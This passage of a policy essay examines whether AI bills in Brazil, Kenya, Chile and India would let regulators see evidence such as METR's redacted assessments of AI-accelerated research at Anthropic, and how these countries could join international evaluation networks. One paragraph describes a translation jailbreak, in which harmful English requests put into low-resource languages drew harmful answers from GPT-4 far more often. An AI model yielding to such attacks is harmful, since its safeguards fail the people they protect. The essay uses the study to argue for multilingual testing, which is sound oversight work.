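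With more access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report had said "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

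METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep other developers from catching up faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain. A regulator would therefore need both the right to see such evidence and people who can weigh it when it is ambiguous.

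Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks of AI agents used inside the companies. They gave METR access voluntarily, and a company can withdraw access when an evaluator becomes inconvenient.

### Whether any bill would give a regulator such access

The EU comes closest to compelling this kind of access. The Commission can demand internal documents, appoint independent experts, and examine a model through an interface or its source code. But an open letter summarised by Uuk objects that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

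None of the bills in the Global South goes as far. Under Brazil's bill, a regulator could ask for the records that Article 30 requires, but those records need not include the developer's internal risk reports or its monitoring of the AI agents its staff use. The bill probably does not cover models that a company uses only internally, which were central to METR's work. So the regulator would have no clear right to ask for some of the most informative evidence.

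The Kenyan Commissioner's powers to inspect systems and demand records look broader, but the bill sets no requirements for models that an inspection could check, and the Commissioner could not enter an office in San Francisco. Chile's 2024 bill provides for audits of high-risk systems only, and nothing published about the government's replacement for it mentions access to models.

Brazil's Chamber could fix part of this with a short amendment letting the regulator demand a developer's full risk report, including material withheld from the public version, and appoint outside experts to read it under a duty of confidentiality. The added burden would be small because the developer would not have to write anything new. The developer might still refuse out of fear of leaks, and the regulator would have to persuade it that the report would be as safe in Brazil as with EU regulators.

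### What a national law could still add

Foreign tests may miss weaknesses in a country's own languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful English requests into Zulu, Guarani, Hmong and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of these languages for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. That model is now obsolete, and the later joint exercise that included Kiswahili found smaller gaps. Still, requiring companies to test in the languages of the countries where they sell would add oversight. None of the bills appears to contain such a requirement, and Brazil's Article 30 does not name any language for the tests that developers would have to document.

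Local users could also report incidents that a foreign authority might not hear about. A family in Recife whose teenager received dangerous medical advice is more likely to complain to a Brazilian office than to one in Brussels. If regulators in several countries received similar complaints, they could ask the developer for its records of the problem. Vietnam's law already requires developers and providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, so the first evidence of whether local reporting works may come from there.

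Rights for affected people are the strongest reason to pass some of these laws. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a computer system confused her late husband with a car owner who had a similar name. No law required an official to explain or review the decision. The paper also cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found that most countries in the Global South have only non-binding AI frameworks. A law granting a right to explanation and human review could help her even if it had no effect on frontier developers, so it would be symbolic only in its claim to control the most powerful models.

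A national law could serve as a fallback if foreign rules became weaker. The EU has already postponed its high-risk duties, and a future Congress could override SB 53. But the national law would have to set out the duties in full. If Brazil accepted whatever a developer filed in Europe, it would save money now but lose the documents if Europe stopped requiring them. Brazil could sensibly compromise by accepting European documents as long as they covered every item listed in its own law.

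The claim that a law gives a country a stronger voice in international talks is less convincing. *The door is open* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion article, urges India to set an example on AI safety for emerging economies. India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026 without an AI law, and frontier developers there made voluntary commitments that included better evaluations in more languages. India's market and diplomacy apparently mattered more than a statute would have. A law might help a smaller country more, by giving its negotiators a concrete model to propose, but no clear example exists yet.

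### Joining international evaluators

A country can begin working on model evaluations before its parliament passes an AI law. The main forum is the network of AI safety institutes launched in November 2024 and since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya was a founding member, but Brazil, Chile and India were not. The other founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

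Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes more than a year before its Senate received an AI bill, and it took part in the network's joint tests that covered Kiswahili. Kenyan officials therefore have practical experience with model testing that the bill's new Commissioner would lack. India's own institute was not part of the founding group, but it could contribute tests in languages that few other members can check.

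Brazil and Chile have mainly taken part in discussions. Like India and Kenya, they signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report. The report reviews published research, so contributing to it can inform officials but gives them no access to unreleased models.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, but developers have let it test some of their models before release since 2024. Its budget of tens of millions of pounds a year and its specialists allow it to offer companies useful findings in return. An institute with a handful of staff would have much less to offer, and would probably have to rely on downloadable models and on what larger members chose to share.

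A new international body might eventually offer smaller countries more than copying the EU's law would. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway have proposed one to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU. The US government opposes international regulation, and without its cooperation the body might get little from American developers.

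Chile's present government does not want to put new duties on developers, so this kind of cooperation is the easiest form of oversight for it to adopt. Brazil has more reason to combine cooperation with a law. Its data protection authority could send some of its new specialists to joint tests while the bill waits in the Chamber, and if the bill passed, they would know better which records to demand.
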